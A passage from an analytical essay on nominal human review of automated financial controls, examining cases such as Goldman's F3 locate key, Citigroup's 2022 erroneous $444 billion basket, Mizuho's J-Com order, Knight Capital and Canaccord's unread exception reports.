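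Goldman had stopped creating new orders before the opening and had begun to cancel those it had already sent, but many were still in place when trading began. Within minutes, about 1.5 million contracts traded, covering 150 million shares. Goldman could have lost $500 million. Exchanges can cancel or reprice clearly erroneous trades, and according to a source in Better Markets' *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions* (2013), NYSE's two options platforms cancelled roughly 80% of the erroneous contracts traded there. Goldman's final loss was about $38 million.

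The Mission Control employee lifted the blocks because he believed he had the authority and nobody objected, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). Both reasons concern his permission to act rather than the orders themselves. He was wrong about his authority. ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) reports that he had not obtained authorisation from the options traders and that nobody had told Mission Control about the new system.

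Silence is weak evidence of approval, since people also stay silent when they are busy or don't know that anything is happening. Like the second confirmation at Morgan Stanley, it let somebody feel that others had considered the decision, although at Morgan Stanley the other person had actually pressed a button to confirm.

Reading the orders would probably have been enough to notice the problem at Goldman. Even someone who knew little about options would have been suspicious of thousands of different ones all priced at exactly $1. This assumes that Mission Control could see the prices. If its staff could see only that messages were leaving too fast, they would have had to call the options desk to find out why. A busy morning can also cause a burst of messages, so staff who had not heard about the new software had less reason to think something was wrong.

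*Bridging the Week* is sympathetic to the bank, arguing that Goldman could have contested the case by saying that its policies were reasonably designed, though imperfect, and that a few employees had violated their spirit if not their letter. This argument has some merit, because an incident that caused no headlines might have brought no charge. But the SEC also found that Goldman had not properly distributed its circuit breaker policies and that the responsible staff did not fully understand them, which makes it hard to treat the lifting as one employee's departure from a sound procedure.

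### Thousands of requests with one key

Another Goldman case, over short selling, involved far more sign-offs and shows more clearly what staff were thinking. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back more cheaply. Before accepting such a sale, an American broker must have reasonable grounds to believe that it can borrow the shares in time to deliver them. Customers request this assurance, called a "locate", in advance.

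Goldman used an automated model to answer most requests, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Goldman, Sachs & Co* (2016). Each morning, banks and brokerages reported how many shares they could lend. Goldman reduced these figures as a precaution and added them up, and the model granted requests until the total ran out. It then held further requests for the Demand Team, ten to twelve people who were supposed to look for other sources. They could, for example, check for returned loans or shares Goldman owned, or call lenders to ask for more.

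From November 2008 to mid-2013, the team examined very few of the requests. It handled about 98% of them with a function called "fill from autolocate", which staff activated with the F3 key. This made the model grant the request as if none of the morning's shares had been promised to anyone else. Suppose lenders had reported 100,000 shares available that morning, and the model had already promised all of them. If another customer then asked for 20,000, the model would hold the request. If a team member pressed F3, the system would compare the 20,000 with the original 100,000 and grant the request. In some cases the team promised millions more shares than lenders had reported that morning.

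Staff could select many requests at once, sometimes 3,000 to 4,000 for a single customer, and grant them all with one keystroke. One team member granted more than 5,486 locates in 35 minutes, or about 2.6 per second, which is too fast to examine each one. The team could hardly have examined every request even at a reasonable pace. At its peak, the model held more than 20,000 requests a day. Twelve people working eight hours without a break would have had about 17 seconds for each request, and finding another source could mean calling a lender.

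The team approved them because it believed the model was too conservative. The model subtracted every share promised in a locate from the available supply, but customers requested far more locates than they used. If customers borrowed only a tenth of what they requested, 100,000 shares could support locates for a million shares. The results largely supported the team's view. Goldman could generally deliver the shares, and its rate of failed deliveries stayed low throughout the period.

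Staff had formed a view of the model and applied it to every request it held, which makes this case different from one in which they stopped caring. Their view was probably right on average, but it was least safe for shares that were hard to borrow. Each day the team used F3 to grant about 488 requests for securities on a public list of those with many failed deliveries. Reviewing only these individually would have cut the work from thousands of requests to hundreds and concentrated it where the staff's view was weakest.

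Goldman recognised in early 2011 that the model was sending the team more requests than the team could handle, but it took about two and a half years to build and introduce a replacement. It let the team keep using F3 in the meantime. Goldman's log gave "autolocate" as the source of the shares whether the model had granted the request itself or a person had made it do so. In 2013, the bank's response to SEC examiners gave them the incorrect impression that the team reviewed each held request individually, when staff had approved thousands with a keystroke.

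After the examination, Goldman discontinued the function. Team members must now find a specific source for each request and record it in the log. They can do this because the new model holds far fewer requests.

### The four signs compared

The signs of nominal review do not carry the same weight in each case.

| Sign | Morgan Stanley, Rochdale's orders | Goldman, circuit breakers | Goldman, F3 key |
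|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Seconds per alert, and a brief conversation before each increase | Repeated lifting within a short period, time per decision unknown | Up to thousands of requests per keystroke |
| Refusals | None among 20 alerts, and no record of a refused increase | Unknown | About 98% of held requests went through F3 without further review |
| Reason given | "Trading style" for both increases | Believed he had authority, and nobody objected | "Autolocate", the same as for the model's own approvals |
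| Planted errors | No known test, but staff released an order with a wrong price | No known test, but staff let through orders wrongly priced at $1 | No known test |

The absence of refused increases at Morgan Stanley is weak evidence, because the SEC lists only five earlier dates on which the desk changed Rochdale's daily limit, and one change was a reduction. The evidence from October 25 is stronger, because the SEC established what staff did not consider when they approved the second increase. The numbers alone are conclusive for the F3 key.

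Two of the cases contain real errors that served a similar purpose to errors planted to test staff, which none of the firms is known to have used. They are poor tests, since each is a single episode that came to light because something had gone wrong. But unlike approval times, they show that in both cases a person let through something the software had correctly stopped.

### Orders from a person and orders from a machine

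The representative could ask Miller what he meant by his orders, which is impossible with a faulty program. But Miller could lie, and he designed his orders to look like those of an ordinary large customer. They arrived every half hour in steady amounts, for a well-known share, from a broker that had made large trades before. Reading them more slowly would not have revealed much, because the useful information was about Rochdale's finances and was not in the orders.

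Goldman's $1 orders had no plausible explanation and nobody was trying to hide the fault, so anyone who looked at their prices could have spotted it. The options traders also had no obvious reason to mislead a colleague who asked whether they had meant to send the orders. The difficulty was speed, because about 16,000 orders left Goldman in under an hour and 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the opening. Miller, by contrast, needed a whole day to send his orders, and the Morgan Stanley desk had several chances to reconsider. When a machine is producing the errors, a reviewer who releases orders before asking about them may have very little time to reverse the decision.

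The cases are also imperfect examples of people approving automated decisions unread because of where the orders came from. At Morgan Stanley, a person had chosen the trades and staff overrode the software. The circuit breakers are a closer example, since lifting them let a program's orders reach the market without anyone examining them. But the program had not proposed those orders to Mission Control, and the employee was again overriding an automated block.

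The F3 key is closer still in one respect, because the model was designed to pass unresolved requests to people for a decision. But the model had no shares left to promise and had not recommended granting the requests. Staff made it start again from the morning's total because they believed it was too conservative.

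## Do warnings make traders check their own orders?

The staff at Morgan Stanley and Goldman were judging orders that other people or programs had produced. Traders warned about an order they have just typed should find it easier to judge, because they know what they meant to do. On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. The trader checked the total, overrode hundreds of warnings and confirmed the order. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the rest. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2024) and Prudential Regulation Authority both fined the bank, and their notices give an almost minute-by-minute account of the morning.

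### Why the trader's own check passed

It was a bank holiday in Britain, but most European exchanges were open. A client asked to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares worldwide. The deal would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices, so the trader set out to sell European shares to offset part of the risk. An Excel add-in that could break the index down into individual shares was not working, so at 08:54 the trader entered the basket directly into PTE, the desk's order management system, using a ready-made list for the MSCI Europe index without Britain.

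PTE let traders set the size of a basket in dollars, using the "Notional" field, or in index units, using the "Quantity" field. The trader typed 58 million into "Quantity". Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket was more than 7,600 times too large. It contained 349 orders in 13 countries.

The trader then checked the total in a field called Value at Benchmark, which multiplied the number of units by the index's closing price from the day before. PTE took that price from an external data feed. The feed was down, and PTE used −1 as the price instead:

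58,000,000 × (−1) = −58,000,000

With the right price, the field would have shown about $444 billion. Instead, it showed 58 million with a minus sign. The trader expected to see 58 million, may not have found a minus sign odd on a sale, and clicked "Execute".

The total looked right only because of the error, and a correct order would probably have failed this check. Shares worth $58 million come to about 7,548 units of the index, so if PTE had converted the dollar amount into units, the field would have shown −7,548.

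The trader had entered the order by hand but accepted the software's figure for its size without comparing it with anything else, even though other fields on the same screen showed the true value. This part of the episode most resembles automation bias.

### 711 warnings

At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings in a single list. It showed 18 at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. Two options appeared below the list, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". PTE did not require the trader to scroll before choosing, and the trader chose to override.

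Of the 711 warnings, 65 reported hard blocks and 646 were soft. Most of the soft warnings concerned individual orders worth more than $50 million or exceeding 30% of the share's average daily trading volume.

These warnings contained enough information to reveal the mistake. A basket worth $58 million can't include two orders worth more than $50 million each, so two lines showing orders that large would have been enough. Neither regulator lists the 18 visible lines, but some of them probably showed such orders. However, each line described a single order, so the trader would have had to work out what it implied about the whole basket.

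PTE also had a soft warning for any basket worth more than $100 million. This basket triggered it, but the message, at the bottom of the list, read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". Wave notional is the basket's total value. The FCA criticised Citigroup for letting traders override the list without scrolling through it, which was clearly bad design. But a trader who scrolled down to look for the total would have found that PTE could not calculate it.

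The trader may also have been used to this window, since the trader in the November 2020 episode said it appeared often. The $100 million warning may have been ordinary, since this trader was expecting an exposure of more than $1 billion that morning. How often traders on the desk overrode such warnings is unknown.

### One missing price, two failed checks

The Value at Benchmark field and the warning about the basket's total both needed the index price, so the missing data disabled both of these seemingly separate safeguards.

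Suppose that each of two checks misses a share *m* of errors when the feed is working, independently of the other, and misses all of them when the feed is down. If the feed is down for a share *d* of the time, the probability that an error gets past both is

*d* + (1 − *d*)*m*²

If two checks use the same feed, each misses 5% of errors, and the feed is down 1% of the time, about 1.25% of errors get past both, compared with 0.25% if the feed never fails. Adding a third check that uses the same feed only reduces this to about 1.01%, because nearly all the remaining errors occur while the feed is down. A third check that uses different data would reduce it much further.

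When the price was missing, the warning indicated that it had no value to show, but the field still displayed a number that looked real. An empty field would have been safer, because the trader would have had to look for the total elsewhere.

### The final confirmation

The trader had one more chance to catch the error before the order left PTE. The FCA's Final Notice describes a "Final Trade Confirmation" box that showed the number of remaining orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK", although the total was displayed correctly and was more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended.

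The notice gives no reason. The trader had already checked the size and found the expected number, so the box may have seemed like a formality. It is hard to blame the whole episode on missing data or a long list, because at this step the box was short and the figure was right, yet the trader still approved the order.

### What stopped most of the order

Automatic controls stopped most of the basket, as the FCA's figures show:

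| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in PTE stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trader confirmed | 291 | $196 billion |
| CitiSmart did not accept | 7 | $7 billion |
| Algorithm began to execute | 284 | $189 billion |
| CitiSmart suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

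Subtracting $163 billion from $189 billion leaves $26 billion, $1.4 billion more than the $24.6 billion given for the orders that remained free to trade. The difference matches the amount sold, so the $24.6 billion is probably what was still unsold.

PTE's hard blocks applied to individual orders worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares. The London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. London's hard block on orders above 95% of a share's average daily volume covered only orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms. According to the FCA, applying it to this basket would have stopped every order.

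CitiSmart, the program that held the execution algorithms, rejected seven orders because data was missing or markets were closed for the holiday. It later suspended 242 more, apparently mostly because they were generating messages too fast. The control on large price moves caught only eight orders. Citigroup had loosened that control's limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

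The algorithm also limited the damage. The trader had chosen VWAP, which spreads an order over the day, so in almost 14 minutes Citigroup sold less than 1% of the $189 billion. Sales still averaged about $1.7 million a second. Within five minutes, the MSCI index of European shares outside Britain was down just over 4% from its previous close.

### The people watching the alerts

Citigroup had staff whose job was to notice this kind of problem. As the orders reached CitiSmart, it generated 284 alerts in six seconds, one for each order, because every order was worth more than $25 million. The alerts appeared on a monitoring screen but did not stop the orders. Staff could see on the screen that every order came from the same desk and trader.

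The team that normally watched this screen was on scheduled leave. At 08:48, eight minutes before the order, it had handed the monitoring over to the Electronic Execution desk, which mainly looked after clients' orders and did not usually monitor suspensions of the bank's own orders. The monitoring team was also short of staff, with one position vacant for a year.

The Electronic Execution desk did not escalate the alerts or the suspensions. When the market fell, its staff answered clients' questions about it, called other trading desks and searched the news for an explanation, although the evidence was on a screen they were supposed to be watching. They learned that Citigroup was involved only when a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled the order.

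A second team monitored the bank's trading for signs of a disorderly market. Its software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and those 226 covered most of the value of the suspended orders. At 09:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, the team emailed the Electronic Execution desk. The team got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The people monitoring the orders had better figures than the one the trader had relied on, but they did not know how much the trader had meant to sell. A large order is not necessarily a mistake, so someone would have had to call the trader to find out. Calling would have been reasonable after 284 alerts from one trader in six seconds.

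### What the trader saw at 09:07

The trader found the mistake while checking something else. At 09:07 they opened a separate program that showed the desk's positions and risks, to make sure a junior colleague had correctly booked a placeholder for the client's trade.

The trader expected a long exposure of $1.075 billion, which would gain value if shares rose. The program instead showed a short exposure of $800 million, mostly in European shares and growing rapidly. The trader went back to PTE, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

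This screen showed what Citigroup had actually traded, regardless of what the trader thought the order was. The trader also came to it with a particular number in mind, as they had with the Value at Benchmark field, where they sensibly moved on when the figure matched what they expected. In the windows between the two, the trader only had to choose whether to continue, and chose to. One case is not much evidence, but it suggests that people may check more carefully when they are looking for a number than when they are only asked to click to continue.

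The discovery was also partly luck. Nobody had told the trader to check the exposure after sending a basket, and the monitoring teams had made no progress in finding the cause.

### A short warning at Mizuho

In 2005, an employee of Mizuho Securities in Tokyo ignored a three-word warning, so the length of Citigroup's list is not enough to explain why traders ignore warnings.

On December 8, a customer wanted to sell one share in J-Com, a recruitment company that was listing on the stock market that day, for ¥610,000. At 9:27:56 a Mizuho employee entered an order to sell 610,000 shares for ¥1 each. The order was for 42 times as many shares as J-Com had, which was 14,500 according to *証券取引所が取引参加者に対して負う責任* (Senzu, 2013), an article on Mizuho's later lawsuit against the exchange.

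The terminal displayed the warning "Beyond price limit". The employee saw it but pressed Enter twice to ignore it without checking what it meant, according to SOFTIC's *みずほ証券対東証控訴審* (2013), seminar slides on the appeal in Mizuho Securities v. Tokyo Stock Exchange.

Within two days, a Mizuho spokesman said that the warning "shows up from time to time", so the employee "must have ignored it carelessly" (The Yomiuri Shimbun, *Data entry error behind stock order snafu for Mizuho Securities*, 2005). This is the best available evidence that such warnings were routine, but it is weak because the spokesman was guessing what the employee had been thinking, and "from time to time" could mean every hour or every month.

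According to the summary in *ジェイコム株誤発注事件* (東城, 2010), the Tokyo District Court found in 2009 that Mizuho had never told its staff how to respond to warnings. It had distributed a manual, but the employee had not read it. Mizuho also did not have a second person check an order after a warning. The court had reason to look for faults on both sides because it was dividing the blame between Mizuho and the exchange, but its findings about training and procedure are specific. Together with the spokesman's remark, they suggest that the employee had seen the warning before and had never learned what to do about it.

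There was also some confusion about price limits that morning. The Tokyo Stock Exchange's *To all investors and concerned parties* explains that the exchange bases a newly listed share's daily price limits on its first trading price. J-Com's shares had not yet traded, so the exchange accepted the order. An experienced trader might have dismissed the warning for this reason, but the employee had not asked what it meant.

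Mizuho could have made the warning harder to ignore. Its trading software, Fidessa, let each firm decide which limits to use, who could override a warning and who else should be told. A spokesman for Fidessa's maker says in *Lessons learned*, an article on the trade website Risk.net, that too many blocks would slow a business down and stop people from being effective.

### Who noticed the J-Com order

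Here too, someone found the mistake on a different screen. At about 9:28, one of the employee's colleagues checked the exchange's own terminal for J-Com's first price and noticed an enormous number of shares for sale. The colleague mentioned it to the people nearby, and the employee said the order was theirs. The colleague then looked up the details and tried to cancel the order at 9:29:21, 85 seconds after it was placed.

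At that point Mizuho had sold only 1,822 shares. But a fault in the exchange's software prevented the cancellation, and Mizuho went on selling until it bought back the rest of its own order at about 9:37.

The exchange's staff had also noticed the order within about a minute. The exchange had assigned three people to watch J-Com because it was a new listing, and they found the order on a list of unusually large ones. One of them called Mizuho at 9:29:46, but he gave the wrong code for the share and had to call again. They did much better than Citigroup's monitors, perhaps because they had only one share to watch and a rule for deciding which orders to query.

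The exchange's staff noticed the order but assumed that Mizuho would cancel it, so they waited. At Citigroup the trader took much longer to notice the error, but the cancellation worked.

### When a check can't see the mistake

A limit on the value of an order, one of the most common controls, could not have caught Mizuho's error, because swapping the price and the quantity does not change their product. One share at ¥610,000 and 610,000 shares at ¥1 are both worth ¥610,000, so an employee who checked the total would have seen exactly the number they expected. Something similar happened at Citigroup, but at Mizuho it would have happened even with perfect data.

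In 2001, before Mizuho's error, UBS Warburg meant to sell 16 shares in Dentsu, a newly listed advertising company, at ¥610,000 each, but offered 610,000 shares at ¥16. Either way, the order was worth ¥9.76 million. In an editorial, *Chop off those fat fingers*, Sawyer argued that the UBS mistake should have prompted every firm to check its systems. He guessed that Mizuho's software did not compare orders with the number of shares in existence, and the court later found that Mizuho had set no such limit.

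Mizuho did have some kind of limit on orders, but it interfered with the attempt to buy the shares back. At 9:35:43, an employee found that his buy order exceeded the limit. He bought 500 shares and then switched to the exchange's terminal, which had no limit. SOFTIC does not specify what kind of limit Mizuho had. A limit on value would explain why the sale went through but the buyback order did not, since the sale was worth ¥610,000 on paper and buying back hundreds of thousands of shares at the market price would cost hundreds of billions of yen.

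The same problem arose the following month at Daiwa Securities, where a warning did appear. A trader had an order to sell 25,000 shares in Mitsui Sumitomo Insurance but entered it for Sumitomo Mitsui Financial Group, a different company. Daiwa's system flagged the order because it was for more than 1,000 units. According to *Lessons learned*, the trader overrode the warning because he was used to doing so and was in a hurry, with the market about to open.

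The trader might have overridden the warning even after reading it carefully. The warning was about the order's size, which was correct. Checking the size against the customer's instructions would have confirmed the 25,000 figure and might have made the trader more confident about an order for the wrong company.

### How often a warning is right

Most orders that trigger a warning are probably fine, because mistakes are rare. After the J-Com incident, Japan's financial regulator asked securities firms how many erroneous orders they had placed in 2005. 金融庁's *株式等の売買発注管理に係る一斉点検等の結果について* (2006) reports that 222 firms counted 14,318, or about 26 for every million trades. Of these erroneous orders, 667 were worth more than ¥100 million, but only one led to a loss of that size.

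Suppose a warning appears for every erroneous order and for one in a thousand correct ones. At that error rate, about one warning in 40 would concern a real mistake. Most real warnings would appear on correct orders more often than that. The error rate comes from the firms' own counts, which do not show how many other mistakes people corrected after a warning. Still, it helps explain why an employee might treat a warning as an interruption.

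A warning is more useful if it tells the trader something they don't already believe. The checks in these cases differ greatly in this respect:

| Check | What the person saw | Could it reveal the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Citigroup, Value at Benchmark | −58,000,000, as expected | No |
| Citigroup, warning on the basket's total | No value available | Only by prompting a search for the total |
| Citigroup, warnings on single orders | Hundreds of orders over the limits | Yes, with some reasoning |
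| Citigroup, final confirmation | About $196 billion | Yes |
| Citigroup, exposure screen | Short $800 million, not long $1.075 billion | Yes, and it did |
| Mizuho, price warning | "Beyond price limit" | Yes, if the employee had looked into it |
| Daiwa, size warning | An alert about a correct size | No |

Without independent information, even a careful reader could not have found the errors, but having it was not enough. The trader at Citigroup clicked past the correct total, and the employee at Mizuho ignored a justified warning.

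ESMA recommends making traders retype an order's details before overriding a warning, but how useful this is depends on which details they retype. If PTE had required the quantity, the Citigroup trader would probably have typed 58,000,000 again, which would have matched. If it had required the value in dollars, the trader would have typed the same number, and PTE could have compared it with the $444 billion shown elsewhere on the screen. At Daiwa, the trader would have needed to retype the company's name from the customer's order to catch the error.

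## Were alerts, daily reports and annual certificates read by those who signed them?

Orders go through whether or not anyone reads the alerts, daily reports and annual certificates, so years can pass before anyone notices that the person responsible has not read them. Some people who do read them see a problem but have no way to stop it, and others ask about it and accept whatever answer they get.

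### Knight Capital's 97 emails

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

The New York Stock Exchange was starting a program for retail orders that day, and Knight had written new code for SMARS, its order router. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that a technician failed to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers, and no second technician checked the work. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a marker that had once switched it on. Power Peg used to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that made it stop and had not retested Power Peg. The server therefore kept sending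 child orders for customers' orders that were already complete.

The first signs came at about 8:01 a.m., when a Knight system began generating emails about some other orders, which were meant for trading before the market opened. The emails named SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". By the time the market opened at 9:30, the system had sent 97 of them to a group of staff, but nobody acted on them.

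Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Nobody had to confirm reading them, so the sign-off was missing rather than nominal. The SEC does not say how many similar emails the group received on an ordinary morning, a figure that would help show how reasonable it was to ignore them. The word "disabled" also sounds as if the system had already dealt with the matter, and only someone who knew that Knight had retired Power Peg nine years earlier would have wondered why the emails mentioned it.

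The emails could still have helped after 9:30, but nobody used them to diagnose the fault. In one attempt to fix it, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began running Power Peg too. An engineer who had seen 97 emails naming Power Peg would have had reason to suspect the old code.

### Certificates signed without a careful reading

In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate that the Market Access Rule requires. It should have stated that the firm's controls and procedures complied with the rule, but it stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply. He did not notice the difference. Before signing, he had received a report with sub-certifications from eight senior employees, which contained a similar error. The SEC accepted that his error was unintentional and that he and the eight employees believed Knight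 was complying.

The wording may have come from the separate annual certificate required by FINRA's Rule 3130, which does concern "processes", according to FINRA's *Quarterly Disciplinary Review* (2017). The SEC does not say where Knight's text came from, but anyone used to signing the FINRA certificate could easily have missed the mistake.

Correct wording would not have prevented the loss. The nine would presumably have signed a correctly worded statement just as readily, and it would have been untrue. The more serious problem was the review they relied on. Knight's compliance staff had mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to note that it existed. A chief executive can't recheck every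 system personally, so the signature gives little assurance if staff haven't examined how those systems could fail.

In the case FINRA described in 2017, the signer did not have to rely on anyone else. His firm expected to close before the end of 2012, so it cancelled its annual test of supervisory procedures. The closure took longer than planned, so the firm still owed a certificate by March 31, 2013. On April 26, after FINRA had asked for the paperwork, an employee told the signer he had signed the original in March but it had gone missing. The employee was wrong, but the signer signed a new certificate and dated it March 31.

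The certificate stated that the firm had processes for testing its procedures and had recorded the results in a written report. There was no report, and the signer should have known this because he had approved the cancellation himself. The employee's story probably made signing seem like a formality to replace a lost document.

### Five reports a day

The most detailed record of reports marked as reviewed but not read concerns Jose Centeno, who worked in trading compliance at the broker Canaccord Genuity. Canaccord dealt in thousands of over-the-counter securities, which trade outside the main exchanges and often attract manipulation. FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Jose L. Centeno* (2024) found that Centeno had falsely marked 383 reports as reviewed between January 2019 and September 2021. FINRA filed its complaint in October 2023, and the case went to a hearing, so the decision includes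 his testimony, which settled cases usually lack.

Each day, software picked out trades that might break the rules and listed them in "exception reports". Centeno was supposed to read five of these daily, investigate anything suspicious and take it to the head of trading compliance. Four of them were in a program called eQube, where he completed a review by clicking a button labelled "Reviewed". eQube logged the time of every action, and no user could alter the log.

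According to the log, Centeno let reports pile up for weeks or months and then cleared them in batches. On May 6, 2019, he marked 69 reports containing 62,977 transactions. Going by the average times in the decision, this took him about 21 minutes, a rate of nearly 50 transactions a second.

| Report | What it flagged | Falsely marked | Transactions per report | Average time he spent per report | Time a review would take |
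|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash Sales | Trades in which the shares may not have changed owner | 60 | About 1,900 | 8 to 18 seconds | At least half an hour |
| Marking-the-Open | Trades just after the opening that may have aimed to move the price | 72 | About 400 | 15 to 45 seconds | 3 to 7 hours |
| FID4025 | Certain trades that staff had marked by hand | 53 | About 30 | 18 to 42 seconds | Half an hour to an hour |
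| FID5023 | Trades outside the best available prices | 61 | About 17 | 14 seconds to 13 minutes | No estimate |
| Low Volume | Trades in thinly traded securities | 137 | Unknown | Unknown | No estimate |

The last column multiplies the number of transactions by estimates from the hearing, such as 30 seconds to a minute for each transaction in a Marking-the-Open report. The panel counted more than 85,000 transactions in the 383 reports, but its total for wash sales leaves out two of the four batches in its table. Including them brings the figure to about 144,000, not counting the Low Volume reports.

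Centeno argued that he had received no training, did not know what to look for, and that the task "wasn't humanly possible". The panel rejected this as an excuse for falsifying records, which seems right, since he could have left the reports unmarked. But it is a fairly convincing explanation of why he didn't read them. Three of the five reports alone would have taken four to eight hours a day, and he had other duties, including answering regulators' inquiries.

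His supervisors could have discovered the problem at any time from the log, in which he marked reports on only two days in 2020. A simpler clue was that the shared spreadsheet Canaccord began using in June 2019 to record reviews had no column for the Low Volume report.

Around the start of September 2021, while FINRA was investigating the firm's surveillance, Centeno's supervisors asked him about these reports. He said he had reviewed them "sporadically", and they asked for the documentation. He then added a column to the spreadsheet and put his initials beside 137 randomly chosen reports from 2020, leaving gaps so that the record would match what he had told them. Canaccord gave the record to FINRA. The spreadsheet's metadata later showed when he had made the entries.

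Some of his times were more believable. On September 20, 2021, he spent an average of 13 minutes on each of 27 FID5023 reports, or about 36 seconds per transaction. That would have been enough for a real review, but he admitted at the hearing that he had not reviewed these reports either. Approval times are therefore better evidence when the reviewer doesn't expect anyone to check the times.

Centeno clicked "Reviewed" and reported nothing, in effect dismissing the software's alerts about trades that people or other programs had made. This is closer to releasing a blocked order at Morgan Stanley than to approving a machine's proposal, except that the trades had already taken place.

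### What was wrong at Canaccord

In March 2026, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, penalised Canaccord for failures between 2018 and 2024. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN, the SEC and FINRA Assess an $80 Million Penalty* describes parallel action by the SEC and FINRA. The regulators' findings make Centeno look less like an exception.

Nobody reviewed the Low Volume report for 34 consecutive months, according to Cohen Milstein's *The Risk of Noncompliance*. A report on low-priced shares in the firm's market-making business went unread from May 2019 to December 2021 (Wealth Professional's *Broker‑dealer faces record US$80 million AML penalty in US crackdown*). Staff also filtered reports by hand to shorten them, and a second compliance employee had backdated policies and procedures (Mondaq's *FinCEN Update*).

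FinCEN described Canaccord Genuity's reviewers as few, inexperienced, poorly trained and overwhelmed by the volume, according to GRC Report's *FinCEN Slaps Canaccord Genuity With Record $80 Million Penalty Over AML Failures*. Centeno had told the panel something similar. FINRA had found weaknesses in the firm's monitoring as early as 2016, and in 2025 it suspended the former chief compliance officer (Global Relay's *Canaccord Genuity fined record $80m by US regulators*).

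The panel in Centeno's case could not say what misconduct had escaped detection. The later investigation found that between 2019 and 2022 Canaccord had failed to file at least 160 reports of suspicious activity, covering thousands of transactions (BNN Bloomberg's *Canaccord Genuity fined record US$80 million in U.S. over compliance lapses* (2026)). It is unknown how many of these a careful reader of the five daily reports would have caught.

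In a settlement with Electronic Transaction Clearing, a Dallas broker, FINRA (2023) found that the firm also had limited staff and that its review of surveillance alerts was unreasonable.

### Seeing a problem without a way to stop it

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in one account on PMON, the firm's main risk monitor. The account had a limit of $2 million, but PMON did not display limits or send alerts, so viewers had to know the figure already. PMON also fell behind when trading was heavy.

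Even a viewer who knew the limit could not rely on it to stop orders, because Knight had not connected PMON to the software that sent them. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which source these came from. Somebody at Knight must have had the authority to disconnect the router, but the SEC found that the firm had no clear guidance on when to do so. The router kept sending orders while staff tried to find the fault, and the loss averaged about $170,000 per second over those 45 minutes.

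FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Windsor Street Capital, L.P.* (2018) describes two brokers who repeatedly sold an elderly couple's entire holding in one bank and then bought it back, charging commission each time. The couple lost more than $94,000, nearly half the account's value, while the trading produced over $100,000 in commissions.

Windsor Street relied on supervisors to look through a daily list of trades. The list showed the price and commission of each trade but not the accumulated losses, so suspicious trading was hard to spot. A supervisor who did spot it had no procedure to follow, because the firm did not require anyone to act on it.

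But the supervisors' lack of instructions does not fully explain this case. The large trades recurred every month, and one of the supervisors was the firm's chief executive by the time FINRA interviewed him, so he had authority by then. Windsor Street also received monthly reports that did show the couple's losses and commissions, and it ignored those too.

### Seventy-four alerts about one trader

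Staff at the French bank Société Générale read their alerts and asked questions, but one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, still built up unauthorised bets on share indexes. The bets reached €49 billion in January 2008 and cost the bank €4.9 billion overall.

Kerviel hid each bet by entering a fictitious trade in the opposite direction, so the two cancelled out in the bank's risk figures. He often chose trades with a delayed start date, which banks confirm only a few days before they start. This gave him time to cancel the fictitious trade and enter a new one. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the final report of the bank's internal inspectors, identified 947 trades of this type.

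The fictitious trades kept causing discrepancies in other departments. Accounts differ on how many alerts resulted. *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, a trade press article, gives 93. The tables in the inspectors' interim report, published with Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), add up to 75. The final report lists 74, which is the best figure because the inspectors defined an alert as an email exchange in which a control department had found an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. They linked 39 of the alerts directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other ten.

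Some alerts were weak. Of the 25 from the market risk department, 12 were only lists of portfolios whose figures needed validating. Other alerts concerned much stranger trades. In May 2007, staff noticed a trade that matured on a Saturday. In July, they found one worth €7 billion whose counterparty, "PRE HEDGE", did not exist.

The inspectors found only three cases in which control staff had not followed procedure. Staff wrote to Kerviel or his assistant about discrepancies, received an explanation and closed the matter. Often Kerviel cancelled or changed the trade, which removed the discrepancy. This completed the task of an employee assigned to clear discrepancies, whether or not the explanation was true. In June 2007, accounting staff found differences of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion and were told that somebody had entered the wrong counterparty. They did not tell their superiors, because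 the procedure did not require it.

Kerviel varied his fictitious trades so that different people would handle them, although some of them still saw several. One middle-office employee, whom the report calls Agent 33, raised seven alerts about Kerviel's trades in 2007.

If each of the 39 directly linked alerts had independently had a one in ten chance of exposing Kerviel, the probability of 38 failures would have been

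0.9³⁸ ≈ 0.018

or less than 2%. The alerts were far from independent, because nearly every inquiry led back to Kerviel. When staff wanted proof, he forged it, and the inspectors found seven forged emails. Asking him a fortieth time would have added little.

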